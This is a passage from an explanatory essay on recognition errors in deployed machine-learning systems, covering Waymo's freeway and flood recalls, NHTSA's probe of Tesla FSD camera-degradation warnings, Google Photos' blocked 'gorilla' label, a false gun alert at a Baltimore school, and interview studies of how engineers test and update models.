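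Despite the update, cars were entering closed lanes again by October. After the incidents on 9 November, another car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide.

Waymo's new recall covers 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was working on a remedy on 23 November, and according to Rivers there was still none on 30 November. Wilkins quotes an official description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the fault may lie in recognition, response or both.

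This may not be the same fault each time. One construction zone may have signs and another only cones, so a network that has learned to recognise the zones that caused trouble in spring may still miss a different layout in autumn. The June update may therefore have worked on the cases that Waymo's engineers had in mind. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the error in every layout, but it also prevents Waymo from offering a service it wants to offer.

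A recall over flooded roads was more clearly a planning problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it could not safely cross. A better water detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the flooding. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) traces the recall to an empty car that drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure while it was still developing a final remedy, according to NHTSA.

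### Tesla and obscured cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The software relies on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. It therefore has to detect when its images have become unreliable and warn the driver. The anomaly detector in SMIRK has a similar task.

NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD often fails to detect when its cameras' visibility is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It began investigating in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

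In the crashes that investigators had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. At least part of the fault was therefore a failure to recognize the state of the image, rather than an object in it. It is not known what the driver would have done with an earlier warning.

Tesla began developing an update in 2024, after a fatal crash in 2023. It is hard to judge whether the update works, because in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had received it. The engineering analysis will evaluate Tesla's changes to the detection system, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still asking Tesla for information in July.

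The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Electrek reports that NHTSA is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. Nobody records the same error when a car drives through fog without warning the driver and meets nothing on the road.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo answers criticism of its recalls by pointing to its overall safety. Rivers notes that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to Claims Journal, Waymo also says its technology drastically reduces injury crashes.

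Unlike the school-bus figures, crash rates account for exposure, usually as miles driven, and they matter most to a passenger. But they measure the whole system, not just its object recognition. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, Waymo says that it reduces crashes caused by human impairment, distraction and error. A car that avoids crashes caused by drink or phone use can crash less often than human drivers even if it is worse than they are at recognising a row of cones.

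Recognition errors can also become much more common without noticeably changing the crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year, and one in 50 entries into a closed lane injures someone. If entries rise from 10 to 50 a year, the expected number of injury crashes increases by only 0.8, which is too small to detect against normal year-to-year variation.

None of the 11 incidents from October and November caused a collision, so they did not add to Waymo's crash rate, but they could still have been dangerous. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 entries without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. The people most at risk are construction workers, who were present in some of the zones, according to the California official whom Rivers quotes.

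### A blocked label in Google Photos

Outside driving, companies rarely have to publish what went wrong or how they fixed it. Outsiders can still test publicly available products, as they did with Google Photos, an app that labels users' pictures to make them searchable.

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had mislabelled photographs of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

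In January 2018 Tom Simonite, a journalist at Wired, tested Google Photos on about 40,000 pictures, including many of animals. It found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked these terms. In 2023 Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times repeated the test with 44 pictures. Google Photos still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's photo app.

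Blocking a label adds a hand-written rule after a learned recogniser. Unlike with retraining, an engineer can confirm by reading one line of code that the app will never again show that label on a photograph of a person. However, the app can no longer identify gorillas. Google evidently preferred this to the risk of repeating an error that had caused serious offence.

The block also makes it impossible to tell from search results whether the classifier has improved, because the search comes back empty whether or not the classifier still confuses the two. The tests of 2018 and 2023 therefore establish that the restriction lasted for almost eight years, but they cannot show how often the classifier would still make the error.

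### A false gun alert at a school

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection program made by Omnilert raised an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had misidentified his empty crisp packet as a gun. Police officers drew their weapons and handcuffed him, then searched him and found no gun.

After the recognition error, the school district's security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, because the program is meant to pass possible threats to people for a quick check. On that account, false alerts are expected, and safety depends on how people handle them.

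The number of false alerts people have to reject depends on how many images the program checks as well as its error rate. Suppose a district has 1,000 cameras and the program checks one image a second from each during a seven-hour school day. That is 25.2 million images. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 25 false alerts a day, and nearly every alert would be false because students almost never carry visible guns. Staff who see that many false alerts may stop taking alerts seriously.

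Raising the program's threshold would reduce false alerts but make the program more likely to miss a real gun. B-Human faced the same trade-off with balls and robots' feet. The public learned of the Kenwood alert because armed officers responded to it. A gun that the program misses produces no alert, so nobody would learn of the error unless someone saw the gun or used it.

### How practitioners test and update models

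Accidents and recalls give a distorted picture of ordinary maintenance, because most errors never reach a regulator or a newspaper. Interviews with engineers help fill this gap, but they record what engineers say they do, not how well it works.

In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues presented 18 practitioners with a scenario in which a deep-learning vision model was failing and asked how they would handle it. The practitioners' methods varied widely and often required working with other people. They overlooked some kinds of failure and generally did not use published research tools for finding and correcting errors.

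Balayn and colleagues call for specialised training, better interfaces, and research that represents practitioners' goals more accurately. These recommendations suggest that engineers may not use a tool because they don't know about it, find it awkward to use, or have a different problem from the one it solves. They may also have good reason to be cautious, given how unreliable the published methods proved in You and colleagues' comparison.

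For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about the whole life of a model, in fields that included driverless cars, chatbots and finance. The engineers usually tried to improve a model by changing its data before changing its design, partly because they could test data changes quickly. When a model failed in use, they added the failure to the examples they checked before the next release.

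They also frequently retrained models on recent data and kept an older or simpler version ready in case the new one failed. When an error could not wait for retraining, they added hand-written rules to filter the model's inputs or outputs, as Google did with its photo labels. After retraining a model, an engineer has to check whether each old filter is still necessary and whether it now blocks correct answers from the new version.
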